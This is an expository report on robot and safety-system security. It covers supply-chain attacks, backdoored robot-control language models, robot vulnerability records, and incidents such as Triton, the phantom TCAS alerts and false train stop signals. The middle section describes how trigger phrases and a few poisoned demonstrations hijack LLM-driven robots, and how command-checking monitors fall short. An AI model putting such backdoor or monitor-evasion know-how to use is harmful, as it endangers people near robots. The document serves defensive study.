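By the time the second driver brakes, the gap has shrunk from 30 metres to 21, and the second car is going 12 metres per second (about 43 km/h) faster than the first. The speed difference is the same when the cars collide 1.75 seconds later. If the second driver had been following two seconds behind, the car would have stopped 15 metres short of the first.

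The attacked car cannot count on the driver behind it to be careful. Slowing gently would give that driver more time, but would be wrong if the obstacle were real. A car that has stopped safely can still endanger people if it stays where it is. Wan and colleagues give the examples of a highway exit ramp, where other drivers may come upon the car suddenly, and the road outside a fire station, where it could delay an emergency crew.

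A medical delivery can fail without any collision. Liu and colleagues argue that making a robot unavailable at a critical time can be as serious as making it do something hazardous. Whether it is depends on how long people can wait:

time to notice the problem + time to deliver another way > time to spare

Suppose a patient needs a medicine within 30 minutes, and the robot's trip normally takes 10, leaving 20 minutes to spare. If the robot stops and sounds an alarm, a nurse might notice after 2 minutes and take 8 more to deliver the medicine by hand, so the patient still gets it in time.

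Suppose the robot keeps acknowledging false warnings instead of stopping. It still appears to be working, so nobody checks on it until the medicine is overdue. A defence that replaced the stop with this unnoticed delay would make the patient less safe, but it would look successful if only stops were counted.

The number of robots affected matters too. Steinberg and Gal suggest, without testing it, that an attacker who compromised a shared speech-recognition service could send false warnings to a whole fleet. If six deliveries stalled at once and one nurse had to make them all, at 8 minutes each, the last would be about 50 minutes late. A hospital that relies on one robot to cover for another would also lose its backup.

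The hospital can reduce this danger even if it cannot prevent the false warnings. An alarm that goes off when a delivery falls behind schedule would alert staff to delays they might otherwise miss, as well as to stops, whatever the cause. The alarm would need to run separately from the robot's language model, and enough staff would have to be free to respond.

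## Audits and vulnerability records: inserted code, updates and remote access

An alarm that runs separately from a robot's language model is still software, and a hospital that relies on it has to trust the people who write and update it. A supply-chain attack exploits this trust by tampering with code, data, a model or another component before it reaches the system that uses it. The attacker does not have to go near the robot, and a single change can reach every robot that uses the altered component.

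### Where a robot's parts come from

The company that sells the warehouse cart probably wrote only some of the cart's software. The rest may include hundreds of open-source packages and a perception model that someone else trained, all running on chips bought from suppliers. Updates keep changing the software on the cart.

| Part | What tampering could change | A check that could catch it | What could still get through |
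|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source packages | Anything the package has permission to do, such as changing a speed limit or copying camera images | Compare the code with a version that someone has reviewed | Harmful code that the reviewer missed |
| Chips and their built-in software | Whether the cart verifies its other software at startup | Test samples, and have each chip report what software it started | A flaw in the circuit that does the reporting |
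| Training data | What the model does under a chosen condition | Record who supplied each example, and look for odd ones | A few bad examples among many ordinary ones |
| Model weights | Any decision the model makes | Compare the file's fingerprint with the one the developer published | A backdoor already in the developer's file |
| Updates | Any of the software above, on every cart at once | Verify the developer's signature, and update a few carts first | Code that someone inserted before the developer signed it |

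A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The fingerprint of a weights file is a short code calculated from its contents, which changes if anything in the file changes. If the fingerprint matches the one from the developer, nobody has altered the file since the developer published it. The file could still have been flawed when it was published, just as the distance reading was false even though it was signed.

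Chips are a special case because the other checks may depend on them. Many devices have a security component that verifies the device's software at startup. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for such a component. The flaw was a mistake, not the result of tampering, and Caliptra's developers have fixed it.

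Training data is hard to check because there is so much of it. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out that robot developers often build on large models trained on internet data they cannot fully inspect, so a robot may inherit a backdoor from data its maker never saw. The paper adds that many of these models are too large for a robot's own computer and run in the cloud. The owner must then trust a remote copy of the model and the connection to it.

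Testing the finished model instead works well for faults that occur by chance, but it can easily miss a backdoor, because the attacker chooses what triggers it. If a model drops its load on one trip in 100, there is a better than 99.99 percent chance that it will do so at least once in 1,000 test trips. If a backdoor responds to only one of a million phrases that testers might try, 1,000 different phrases picked at random have only a 0.1 percent chance of including it.

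A backdoor may remain a problem even after it is found. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) explains that a backdoor in a model's weights goes wherever the model goes, and is difficult to remove without costly retraining or an unlearning procedure.

### Backdoors in robot-control models

Developers often adapt a general language model to a particular robot with an adapter, a small add-on file that changes the model's behaviour without replacing the model. They also share adapters on public websites. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) tests what happens when a robot's builder unknowingly installs an adapter with a backdoor. The attacker controls only the adapter, and the robot's other software works as designed. The backdoor stays inactive until a user's instruction contains a particular phrase.

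Xie and Wei-Kocsis tried this with four language models, in a simulation and on a small wheeled robot. When the phrase was present, in 83 percent of trials on average, the robot made the movement the attacker had chosen instead of the one the user had asked for. Without the phrase, it did what the user asked more than 93 percent of the time and still responded in under a second.

The untampered system had followed nearly 100 percent of instructions correctly, so a careful operator might notice the difference. But the operator could easily blame the adaptation, since adapting a model can make it slightly worse at some things. The harmful commands were in the correct format, so the robot's ordinary software did not reject them.

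The defence was a second language model that compared each command with the user's request and blocked any that did not match. This cut the attack's success rate to about 20 percent with little effect on normal commands, but the robot took 8 to 9 seconds to respond. The warehouse cart, at 2 metres per second, would travel 16 to 18 metres in that time. The check could be used to approve a destination before the cart sets off, but it is too slow to help the cart avoid a person.

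The cart's designer could let stop commands skip the check, but then a backdoor could still stop the cart. The check also catches only commands that contradict the request, so it might miss a backdoor that sends the cart to the correct shelf at a dangerous speed.

An attacker may not need to supply a whole adapter. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained a robot arm to place a Lego brick on a square, using 320 recorded demonstrations and zero, one or three tampered ones. They measured how often the arm completed the task within 30 seconds.

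| Tampered demonstrations | Success, ordinary instructions | Success, trigger word present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

With three tampered demonstrations, the arm moved to a fixed position and stayed there whenever the trigger word was present. A monitor that checks for collisions or excessive speed would be unlikely to intervene, because the arm would appear to have stopped safely.

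The unfamiliar word lowered even the untampered model's success rate (top row), so the backdoor accounts only for the fall from 27.8 percent to zero, not the whole fall from 50. The evidence for that effect is strong, since the arm failed all 90 times. The evidence that tampering left normal performance unchanged is weaker, because each model had only 30 attempts with ordinary instructions. With so few attempts, a measured success rate of 50 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 33 to 67 percent.

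The experiment covered one task, one arm and one trigger word. Bühler and Schutera note that a shared collection of robot data on the LeRobot platform had about 22,900 demonstrations. If an attacker needs to tamper with the same share of the data, about 1 percent, they would have to alter around 230 demonstrations. If only the absolute number matters, a handful might be enough. Bühler and Schutera leave this question open, but it matters to auditors because three bad demonstrations would be much harder to find than 230.

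Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, built backdoors that make a robot carry out a sequence of movements chosen by the attacker, which is harder than freezing its arm. On a real arm, the attack worked in 50 percent of trials, while the arm still succeeded at 60 percent of ordinary tasks.

Defences were tested in simulation against a backdoor that worked 75 percent of the time. Screening instructions with a language model reduced this to 55 percent, and adding noise to the camera images made no difference. An instruction to perform only normal tasks stopped the backdoor completely, but the robot also failed every normal task.

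In all three studies, the researchers installed the tampered data or model themselves, so the success rates do not show how often attackers manage to get a backdoor into a robot.

### Monitoring software as a way in

Monitoring software is a useful target for supply-chain attacks because it can often reach everything it monitors. Orion, made by the US company SolarWinds, monitors the computers and devices on an organization's network. It has to connect to them and often stores their passwords. SolarWinds had also advised customers to exclude Orion's folders from antivirus scans because the scans could interfere with the software.

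In 2020, attackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service inserted hidden code into SolarWinds's Orion software. They added it while SolarWinds's computers were building the program from its source code, so the source code that developers saw still looked clean. SolarWinds then signed the altered program and sent it to customers as a normal update, which about 18,000 of them installed. The hidden code could wait up to two weeks before doing anything. The security company FireEye discovered the attack that December, about nine months after the first altered updates went out.

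Checking the signature would not have helped customers, because the signature was genuine. SolarWinds might have caught the tampering by building the program on a second computer and comparing the results, if the attackers had not reached both.

According to the US government, the attackers went on to break into the networks of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly 0.6 percent of the customers who had installed the altered update. The hidden code had also opened a way into the other customers' networks, but the attackers apparently did not use it.

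Attackers can also get in through tools that only inspect other software. Trivy, an open-source scanner maintained by Aqua Security, checks software for known flaws, and many developers run it automatically each time they build a new version. In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected most of the version labels of a related component, so projects set to use an older, trusted version received malicious code. The code collected passwords and keys from the computers it ran on. Aqua Security confirmed the compromise.

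Projects that had specified the component by its exact fingerprint, instead of a version label, did not receive the redirected code. But a project that specifies code this way also does not receive security fixes until someone changes the fingerprint.

Both attacks targeted ordinary computers, so their relevance to robots is an inference, though a fairly direct one for the warehouse cart, whose remote monitoring link reaches the whole fleet. If the link can install software, someone who controls it could replace every cart's safety monitor. A robot maker that runs a scanner before each release might likewise expose the keys it uses to sign updates. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target credentials, cloud services and update channels, though attackers have also written malware for an industrial safety controller.

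### The same kind of failure by accident

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon, a security monitor that checks computers for signs of intrusion, caused worldwide disruption without any attacker. Part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where it can monitor and block almost anything, but a mistake there can crash the whole computer.

On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules that used 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Testing had not revealed the mismatch, because earlier rules accepted any value for the missing item.

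CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, but by then they had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed procedures.

As with SolarWinds, the update came from the real developer through the normal channel, so checking its origin would not have helped. Sending it to a few computers first would probably have helped. CrowdStrike already released new software versions this way, but not detection rules, which it wanted to deliver quickly to protect customers from new threats. It has since started releasing the rules in stages too.

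A staged release protects less well against an attacker than against a mistake. Suppose a company sends an update to 10 of its 1,000 carts and waits a day before updating the rest. If the update crashes the carts at startup, the company loses the use of 10 carts instead of 1,000. If the update contains hidden code that waits two weeks, as Orion's could, all 1,000 carts will have it before anything looks wrong. And if the update repairs a security flaw, the delay leaves 990 carts vulnerable for another day. Manufacturers therefore need a faster way to release urgent repairs, especially as laws increasingly require them to supply security updates, but a faster release allows less time to notice a mistake.

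Restricting what a monitor can do inside the operating system can also limit the damage. Linux, which many robots use, has a feature, eBPF, that lets monitoring tools run small programs in its core after a verifier has checked them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Claude found more than a hundred flaws in this verifier, of a kind that can let it approve a program it should reject. Linux's maintainers are repairing them. The verifier still prevents many crashes, but it may not stop an attacker who knows about one of the flaws.

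### Remote access to robots

Many of the robots that security researchers have examined lack protections that have long been standard on ordinary computers. The security company IOActive (2026) compared its findings on three consumer robots with its audits from 2017. The earlier robots had network services that required no login, and they accepted software updates without checking a signature. None of the three newer robots had any of the basic protections that IOActive had recommended.

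One of the three robots was an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears, which accepted motor commands from up to 70 metres away without a login. Another was a window-cleaning robot, and a stranger could switch off its suction motors while it was working. Three robots are too few to represent the market, but they show that these old flaws can still cause injuries.

In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published details of flaws in the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. Someone within Bluetooth range could, without a password, take full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. One cause was a Unitree cloud service that gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking that the customer owned it. Laflamme believes that a compromised G1 could pass the attack on to others nearby, but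 he tested this with only two robots in one room.

A safety filter that ran on the same computer would offer little protection, because an attacker with full control could switch it off. The attacker would not have to find a task that defeated the filter, which Bao and colleagues had to do on their G1.

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July, before Laflamme published. When The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) covered the flaws in August, nobody had verified which versions of the robot's own software were safe. Unitree released a new version on September 1 that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it.

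Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, published an advisory on three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of the controller app for the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. The first let anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. The other two let an attacker join an operator's session unnoticed, or cut the operator off and prevent them from taking back control. No fix had been reported as of early December 2026.

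A robot's emergency stop, like the warehouse cart's stop button, may need to work without a login so that people can use it quickly. But anyone pressing a physical button has to be next to the machine, where they can see what it is doing and others can see them. On the Vision 60, anyone on the Wi-Fi network could trigger the stop, perhaps from another room, and could also do much more than stop the robot.

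A safer design might let anyone nearby stop the robot but require a login to steer or restart it. An attacker could still cut the operator's connection, so the robot would need another way to stop, such as a physical button or a separate radio link.

### The robot-flaw database

On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software that runs them. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarized the group's first analysis, which used data up to November 16.

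| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All assessed records: an attacker could use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robots only: usable over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robots only: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robots only: could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgment | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

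Only 8 of the 1,134 flaws required an attacker to touch the hardware. The other 229 presumably required some existing access, such as an account on the machine. Locking a robot in a room would therefore do little against most of the known flaws, though it would help against attackers who have to be close by.

A flaw can enter the database only after someone has found it and made it public. Researchers usually report a flaw to the manufacturer or to an organization that can assign it a CVE number, the standard label for publicly known flaws. The records therefore reflect which products researchers can get hold of and choose to examine. A robot with no records may be secure, or nobody may have tested it.

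VicOne, the company behind the robot-dog demonstration with the flyer, helped build the database. The Robotic Hacking Village, the same group's gathering for people who want to try hacking robots, describes its organizers as the researchers behind VicOne's robotics lab. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, VicOne also handles reports of flaws in robots and assigns CVE numbers to the flaws.

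VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community vendor-neutral. VicOne has useful expertise, but it also sells robot security products, so it benefits if people believe robots are insecure. This incentive matters most for the 31.8 percent figure, which depends on the group's judgment of what could happen physically. The group stresses that the figure does not describe proven attacks.

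In AI software, 90 percent of flaws had a confirmed fix, compared with 49.8 percent in robots. Some of this gap may come from differences in record-keeping. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can see when its developers repair it. A robot maker may repair a flaw without saying so, or release a fix that nobody outside the company has checked, as with the G1's new software. A confirmed fix also does not protect robots whose owners have not installed it.

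These figures count flaws, so they do not give a rate of attack. Calculating that rate would require the number of attacks, the number of robots in use and how long they were in use. A single record may cover a flaw that affects a dozen research robots or hundreds of thousands of household ones.

A researcher found that credentials taken from one Shark robot vacuum could be used to send commands to others because the credentials' permissions were too broad. He confirmed this on two vacuums that he owned. In one day, he also saw replies linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers on the network, so the flaw potentially exposed a very large number of machines. There is no public evidence that criminals used it. Shark's manufacturer repaired the flaw in its cloud service in July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything.

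The database is more useful for deciding what to fix. Someone buying a robot can check whether its manufacturer has repaired known flaws, and a regulator can see which basic protections are often missing. To find out how often attackers use these flaws, someone would have to investigate incidents and record normal operation.

### Searching Autoware for weak points

Software audits can also look for weaknesses before anyone reports them. Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues examined 185 packages of Autoware, the open-source self-driving system, in *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (August 2026). They used static analysis, which inspects code without running it, to trace how outside information could affect the vehicle's movement.

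The analysis found 1,375 rules for safety-relevant decisions, such as when to stop or give way, and 482 possible routes from an outside input to a safety-relevant output. One route starts with the heartbeat of an external emergency stop, a regular message showing that the connection still works, and ends at the vehicle's emergency command. As with the warehouse cart, someone who can block these messages may be able to stop the vehicle.

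Of 2,274 input checks in Autoware, 1,789 test whether a value is within a certain range, but only 22 test whether data are too old or have stopped arriving. A range check would not catch a replayed sensor reading. The low number gives a reviewer somewhere to look, but it does not prove that a check is missing, since some data do not go out of date and a single check can protect many later steps.

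Haque and colleagues then tried to confirm the weaknesses by running the code. They selected 740 places in Autoware and had two language models write programs to test them with difficult inputs. Only 652 of the 2,960 programs ran. Many of these tested simplified substitutes that the models had written for parts of Autoware they could not connect to. All 37 crashes happened in such substitutes, so the team confirmed none of the weaknesses.

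As the paper emphasizes, that result does not show that Autoware is secure, because most of the tests never reached its real code. The 482 routes do not show that it is insecure either, because the method for finding them was approximate and an attacker may be unable to use some of them. The team also ran each working test for 60 seconds instead of the planned 600, and did not test a physical vehicle.

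The two language models were also small and ran on a single desktop computer. In December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that Claude had found 11 of 21 known flaws in existing software without hints. That was a different task, but it suggests that a more capable model might get further with Autoware. That model would still need to run the real code, since the better of the two models in the Autoware study produced many programs that compiled only because it had left that code out.

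The study also excluded supply-chain tampering. Its map of Autoware describes the public source code, so a vehicle's owner can rely on the map only if the vehicle's software was built from that code. In the SolarWinds attack, the finished program did not match its source code.

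## Incident reports: safety systems attacked or falsely triggered

Code audits can find routes an attacker might use, but only incidents show what happens outside a laboratory. The best-documented incidents involve safety systems with little or no learned AI: the emergency controllers of a petrochemical plant, the collision alarm on airliners, and two radio systems for stopping trains. These systems are useful precedents for robots because they are widely deployed, are authorized to intervene, and have public incident records.

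### Malware in a plant's safety controllers

Petrochemical plants usually keep the computers that run the process separate from those that shut it down in an emergency, which are called a safety instrumented system. According to Cisco, this system compares process measurements with fixed limits, raises an alarm if they fall outside them, and puts the plant in a safe state. Cisco says more than 15,000 sites have one such system, Schneider Electric's Triconex.

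In 2017, intruders installed malware, now known as Triton, on the Triconex safety controllers of a plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they reached the safety system by moving through the plant's office and industrial networks. When they first used the malware in June, the plant shut down, but staff blamed a mechanical problem. In August, several controllers detected an anomaly and the plant automatically went into its safe state again. This time, the investigation uncovered the malware, whose bugs had caused the anomaly.

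The August shutdown was a sensible response to compromised controllers, though it looks like a false trip because the chemical process was not in danger. A plant that kept running through such anomalies would have lost less production but might never have found the intruders.

The FBI says that Triton gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system. They could have shut the plant down at will, or kept the controllers from acting in an emergency. A disabled safety system does no harm until the process becomes dangerous. Suppose the process becomes dangerous once in 10 years, and working controllers fail to respond 1 time in 1,000. An accident would then happen about once in 10,000 years with working controllers, but about once in 10 years with disabled ones, and nobody at the plant would know that the risk had changed. An attacker who could also disturb the process could create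 the dangerous condition instead of waiting for it to occur.

Nobody has established publicly whether the intruders planned an accident or a shutdown, or were only securing access for later. The August shutdown is poor evidence of their aim because it was apparently a mistake. In January 2018, the security blog samvartaka (2018) described physical damage as the alleged purpose. The US government's first report, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *ICS-CERT Publishes Malware Report on ‘HatMan’ (TRITON or TRISIS)* (2017), warned that bugs might be preventing the malware from having its intended effect. The FBI later called Triton the first attack designed to allow physical damage and loss of life. This description is strong evidence that the malware could cause such harm, but weaker evidence that the intruders had decided to cause it.

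In December 2017, SecurityWeek reported that the security company CyberX thought Iran was probably behind the attack. The US government has since attributed it to a Russian state research institute, and in March 2022 it unsealed an indictment of one of the institute's employees. After the August attack, the intruders broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded, which suggests that they were still interested in it.

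It also took time to work out who else was at risk. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by Dragos, which had investigated the malware, described Triton as highly targeted and probably no immediate threat to other Schneider Electric customers. Triton worked only on a particular controller model with particular software versions, so it could not have spread to thousands of customers as SolarWinds' compromised monitoring software did. But the FBI warned in 2022 that attackers could design something similar for other safety systems. Schneider Electric had released a repaired version of the controller in June 2018, but some plants were still using older versions.

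The FBI recommends keeping safety controllers on an isolated network. If other programs need the controllers' data, it advises a one-way gateway, which lets readings out but no commands in. It also recommends an alarm whenever a controller's physical key switch is in the position that allows reprogramming. The warehouse cart's owner could similarly let the remote monitoring link read the person-detecting sensor but not change its software, so a technician would have to walk to the cart to update the sensor.

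### Phantom aircraft near Washington

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an airliner's last protection against hitting another aircraft. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and works independently of air traffic control. A traffic advisory warns pilots that another aircraft may be a threat. A resolution advisory gives them a maneuver, such as a climb or descent, which they must begin immediately even if a controller has told them otherwise. Pilots usually fly the maneuver themselves, but this rule gives the advisory nearly as much control over the aircraft as an automatic system would have.

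On the morning of March 1, 2025, pilots approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received collision warnings about an aircraft that nobody could find. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) reports that the alerts continued for just over three hours. One crew told controllers, who knew of no aircraft there, that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025).

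Accounts differ on how many flights the alerts affected. In a letter based on a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) briefing, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) reported ten resolution advisories and three go-arounds, in which pilots abandon a landing and circle back. Their count covers the first week of March and includes Coast Guard aircraft. Longo and colleagues identified eight aircraft with resolution advisories on March 1 and two more with only traffic advisories.

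No aircraft came too close to another, according to OPSGROUP, an organization for flight crews and operators. The false alerts still created a risk because they instructed pilots to descend, and two crews reported being at only about 1,200 feet at the time. RNT Foundation's *False warnings for aircraft landing at Reagan National in D.C* adds that false warnings can eventually lead pilots to respond badly to real ones, a concern that also applies to false terrain warnings. Later that month, a Delta crew leaving the same airport received a resolution advisory because of a military jet about 500 feet below them. They followed it, then asked whether there had been "an actual aircraft" there. The question does not prove that the earlier alerts had made the crew doubtful, but the incident shows the danger of checking before maneuvering.

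### Two explanations for the alerts

The first public explanation was that equipment for detecting or stopping drones had interfered with TCAS. At a Senate hearing on March 27, Senator Ted Cruz blamed testing by the Secret Service and the Navy. He said the FAA had warned both against using the radio band involved, according to *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* (Shepardson, Reuters, 2025). When asked whether this was accurate, the FAA's acting head replied, "Yes, sir, that is correct," according to FlightGlobal.

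The House letter reported in April that an FAA analysis of radio signals had traced the false alerts to Secret Service equipment at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the equipment under certain conditions, but found that the Secret Service had violated them and had not announced that it was switching the equipment on. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Secret Service, had opened an internal investigation.

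The Secret Service denied involvement, telling FLYING that it "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the Washington area on March 1. The wording leaves open whether it used the equipment for another purpose, such as responding to a suspected drone. The two representatives asked that question in their letter.

Longo and colleagues argue that the events were consistent with a deliberate attack, based on recordings of pilots' radio calls and 110 messages that the aircraft automatically broadcast about the alerts. Two manufacturers built the affected aircraft between 2004 and 2021, so a simultaneous equipment fault was very unlikely. The reported distances to the intruder did not fit any single fixed position, which suggested that it was moving along with the aircraft. But the weather was clear enough for pilots to see an aircraft that close, and neither they nor the radar operators found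 one. The researchers concluded that a transmitter on the ground had probably sent signals that imitated a nearby aircraft.

Hoag and Sirigu of Aireon, which tracks aircraft by satellite, reached a more cautious conclusion in *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained* (2025). They found that the intruder always appeared at the same altitude, regardless of the approaching aircraft's altitude, and that this ruled out common TCAS errors. They could not tell from their data whether the source was in the air or on the ground. The area normally has fewer than three resolution advisories a month, so several in one morning almost certainly had a shared cause, which could have been either accidental interference or an attack.

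| Evidence | If counter-drone equipment was the accidental cause | If someone attacked on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| An FAA analysis pointed to Secret Service equipment | Expected | The analysis would have to be wrong or incomplete |
| The Secret Service denied testing that day | Possible if it was using the equipment but not testing it | Expected |
| The intruder behaved consistently like one aircraft | Possible if the equipment sent signals that resembled an aircraft's | Expected |
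| The estimated source was near a restricted area | Expected | Possible if the attacker wanted to cast suspicion on the government |

Longo and colleagues estimated that the source was near restricted airspace, where the Secret Service can legally use counter-drone equipment. This location supports the FAA's explanation more than their own. They suggest that a foreign government could have chosen it to mislead investigators, but offer no evidence that one did. They also acknowledge that the source may have been benign and that "detection alone does not constitute attribution".

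The counter-drone explanation is therefore the better supported of the two, although the evidence for it comes mainly from officials' summaries of an analysis that outsiders cannot check. The paper's strongest contribution is evidence that the signals imitated an aircraft, which "interference" does not fully explain. Both accounts could be partly right. Longo and colleagues note that a counter-drone system could, in principle, create phantom traffic to keep aircraft out of a protected area. The signals would then be deliberate, though their effect on airliners might be unintended.

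Neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board had released an official explanation or a preliminary report when Longo and colleagues wrote their paper, and neither appears to have published one since. Reuters repeated the counter-drone explanation in February 2026, in a report on another disruption to flights near an army base in Texas, but attributed it to the same statements by Cruz and the FAA.

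If the official account is correct, equipment meant to protect Washington from drones triggered TCAS collision alarms on airliners. This would be an example of antagonism between safety and security, and analyzing TCAS alone would not have revealed it.

### The earlier warning about TCAS

Less than six weeks before the alerts, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a warning about two flaws in the same system, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025). One flaw lets an attacker make nonexistent aircraft appear on cockpit displays and possibly trigger resolution advisories, which would be a false trip. The other lets an attacker switch off resolution advisories on some older equipment, which could cause a missed trip. Upgrading the equipment fixes the second flaw, but CISA said no mitigation was available for the first.

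CISA knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaws in the anti-collision system outside a laboratory, and judged this "unlikely" because the attack required very specific conditions. The University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners* (2025) reports that the researchers had demonstrated both flaws on certified equipment of the kind airliners carry.

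Three of the four people who wrote the NDSS paper had also reported the flaws to CISA. They say the Washington alerts contradict CISA's judgment. They reproduced a similar effect, but in a shielded enclosure because the law prohibits such transmissions in the open air, so their test does not show that the attack works outside a laboratory.

CISA's statement covers both whether the effect is possible in ordinary flight and whether an attacker is likely to cause it. The Washington alerts are mainly evidence about whether it is possible. Even if government equipment was responsible, a transmitter outside a laboratory appears to have made several airliners react to an aircraft that did not exist. That is a good reason to look for a mitigation, but it does not show that attackers have become more likely to try.

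The University of Genoa also cites an alert in December 2024, when a Boeing 737 approaching New York maneuvered with no other aircraft nearby. This alone is weak evidence of an attack. Hoag and Sirigu counted more than 5,000 resolution advisories worldwide in February 2025, about 180 a day, so a few are likely to look suspicious by chance. OPSGROUP lists reflections, software problems and accidental interference as ordinary causes of false advisories.

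### Unauthorized stop signals in Poland

Poland's railways have an emergency radio signal, called radio-stop, that makes trains brake. Over one weekend in late August 2023, people sent it without authorization and stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Radio Gdańsk's *False emergency signals halt trains across Poland* (2023). The following Tuesday, the rail network operator reported that false signals had delayed another 25 trains by an average of 7 minutes without endangering passengers, as quoted in TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

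The 25 trains lost just under three hours in total. By comparison, an equipment failure in the traffic-control system in March 2022 delayed 1,328 Polish trains, many of them by more than two hours. *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* (Zubrzycka-Wasil) describes that failure in its account of an audit by the country's Supreme Audit Office. The radio-stop signals attracted attention more because of who might have sent them than because of the delays.

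Brussels Signal (2023) reported that some of the trains' radios had played the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin, and Poland's internal security agency joined the investigation. Police detained two men, one a serving police officer. A foreign saboteur, a prankster or someone who wanted to make the stops look Russian might have played the anthem, and different people may have been responsible in different regions. The problem was not new that August, since the audit that Zubrzycka-Wasil describes covered unauthorized radio-stop signals from 2020 to 2023.

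Analysts also disagreed about whether to call this a cyberattack, because the senders sent a valid command that stopped the trains as designed and did not have to break into a computer. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that anyone with simple radio equipment could apparently do the same.

An open command is useful in an emergency because a railway worker who sees a car stuck on the tracks may have only seconds to stop a train. If the train accepted only signals with a valid password or key, the warning could fail because of an expired key or a radio from another company. However, an open command also lets someone out of sight send the signal to several trains at once.

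A digital railway radio system could make the sender easier to check, but it would not eliminate false stops. According to comments in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*, trains on the digital system GSM-R also brake when they lose the radio connection. One control point serves many more trains than a radio-stop signal can reach, so cutting its connection could stop more trains than a false signal would. The comments cite a 2022 case in Germany in which damaged cables disrupted the system.

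### The cost of replacing an open brake command

In the 1980s, American freight railroads began replacing the caboose, a rear car from which crew members watched the train, with a small device that reports the condition of the rear of the train to the locomotive by radio. The locomotive can also use the device to apply the brakes at the back. *Hacking Trains* (Schneier, 2025) describes the radio link as having no encryption or authentication, only a checksum, which detects errors but does not stop a forged brake command.

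CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) warns that an attacker could exploit a weakness in the protocol to stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. A safety device could therefore cause needless stops or accidents. CISA knew of no case where anyone had exploited the weakness.

The railroad industry had known about the problem for about 20 years. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* (2025) traces the first report to 2005. Researcher Neil Smith found the flaw independently in 2012 and spent years trying to persuade the Association of American Railroads, the trade group responsible for the protocol, to fix it. According to Smith, the association wanted proof from a real railway instead of a laboratory. Such proof is hard to get because a realistic test could damage a train or injure someone.

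Smith and CISA still disagree about how hard the attack would be. Smith said that someone with cheap equipment could carry it out from far away and derail trains or even shut down the national rail system. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need access to rail lines, specialized equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, which would make widespread attacks difficult. Yet CISA's own advisory rates the attack's complexity as low. It may well be fairly easy to attack one train but not the whole country, which would take people or transmitters in many places.

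No manufacturer can fix the protocol alone, because the devices at the two ends of a train have to communicate with each other. Siemens (2025), one of the affected manufacturers, gave this as the reason it could offer no countermeasure for its own products and planned no software fix. A railroad that upgrades gradually must either let its new equipment accept the old commands, which keeps the old weakness, or run new locomotives that cannot use the emergency brake on older devices.

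About 25,000 locomotive devices and 45,000 rear devices need upgrading, according to SecurityWeek. The think tank FDD (2025) reported Smith's estimate that this could take more than five years and cost more than $7 billion. That comes to about $100,000 per device, so the estimate presumably either covers much more than the devices or is too high. The association chose a new protocol in May 2025. SecurityWeek reported that upgrades would begin in 2026, but Smith told Cybersecurity Dive that the new systems would not be ready before 2027.

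The expense comes partly from the long delay and the size of the network. A robot maker that builds authentication into a stop signal from the start does not have to replace equipment on thousands of machines later.

### From known incidents to a rate of attack

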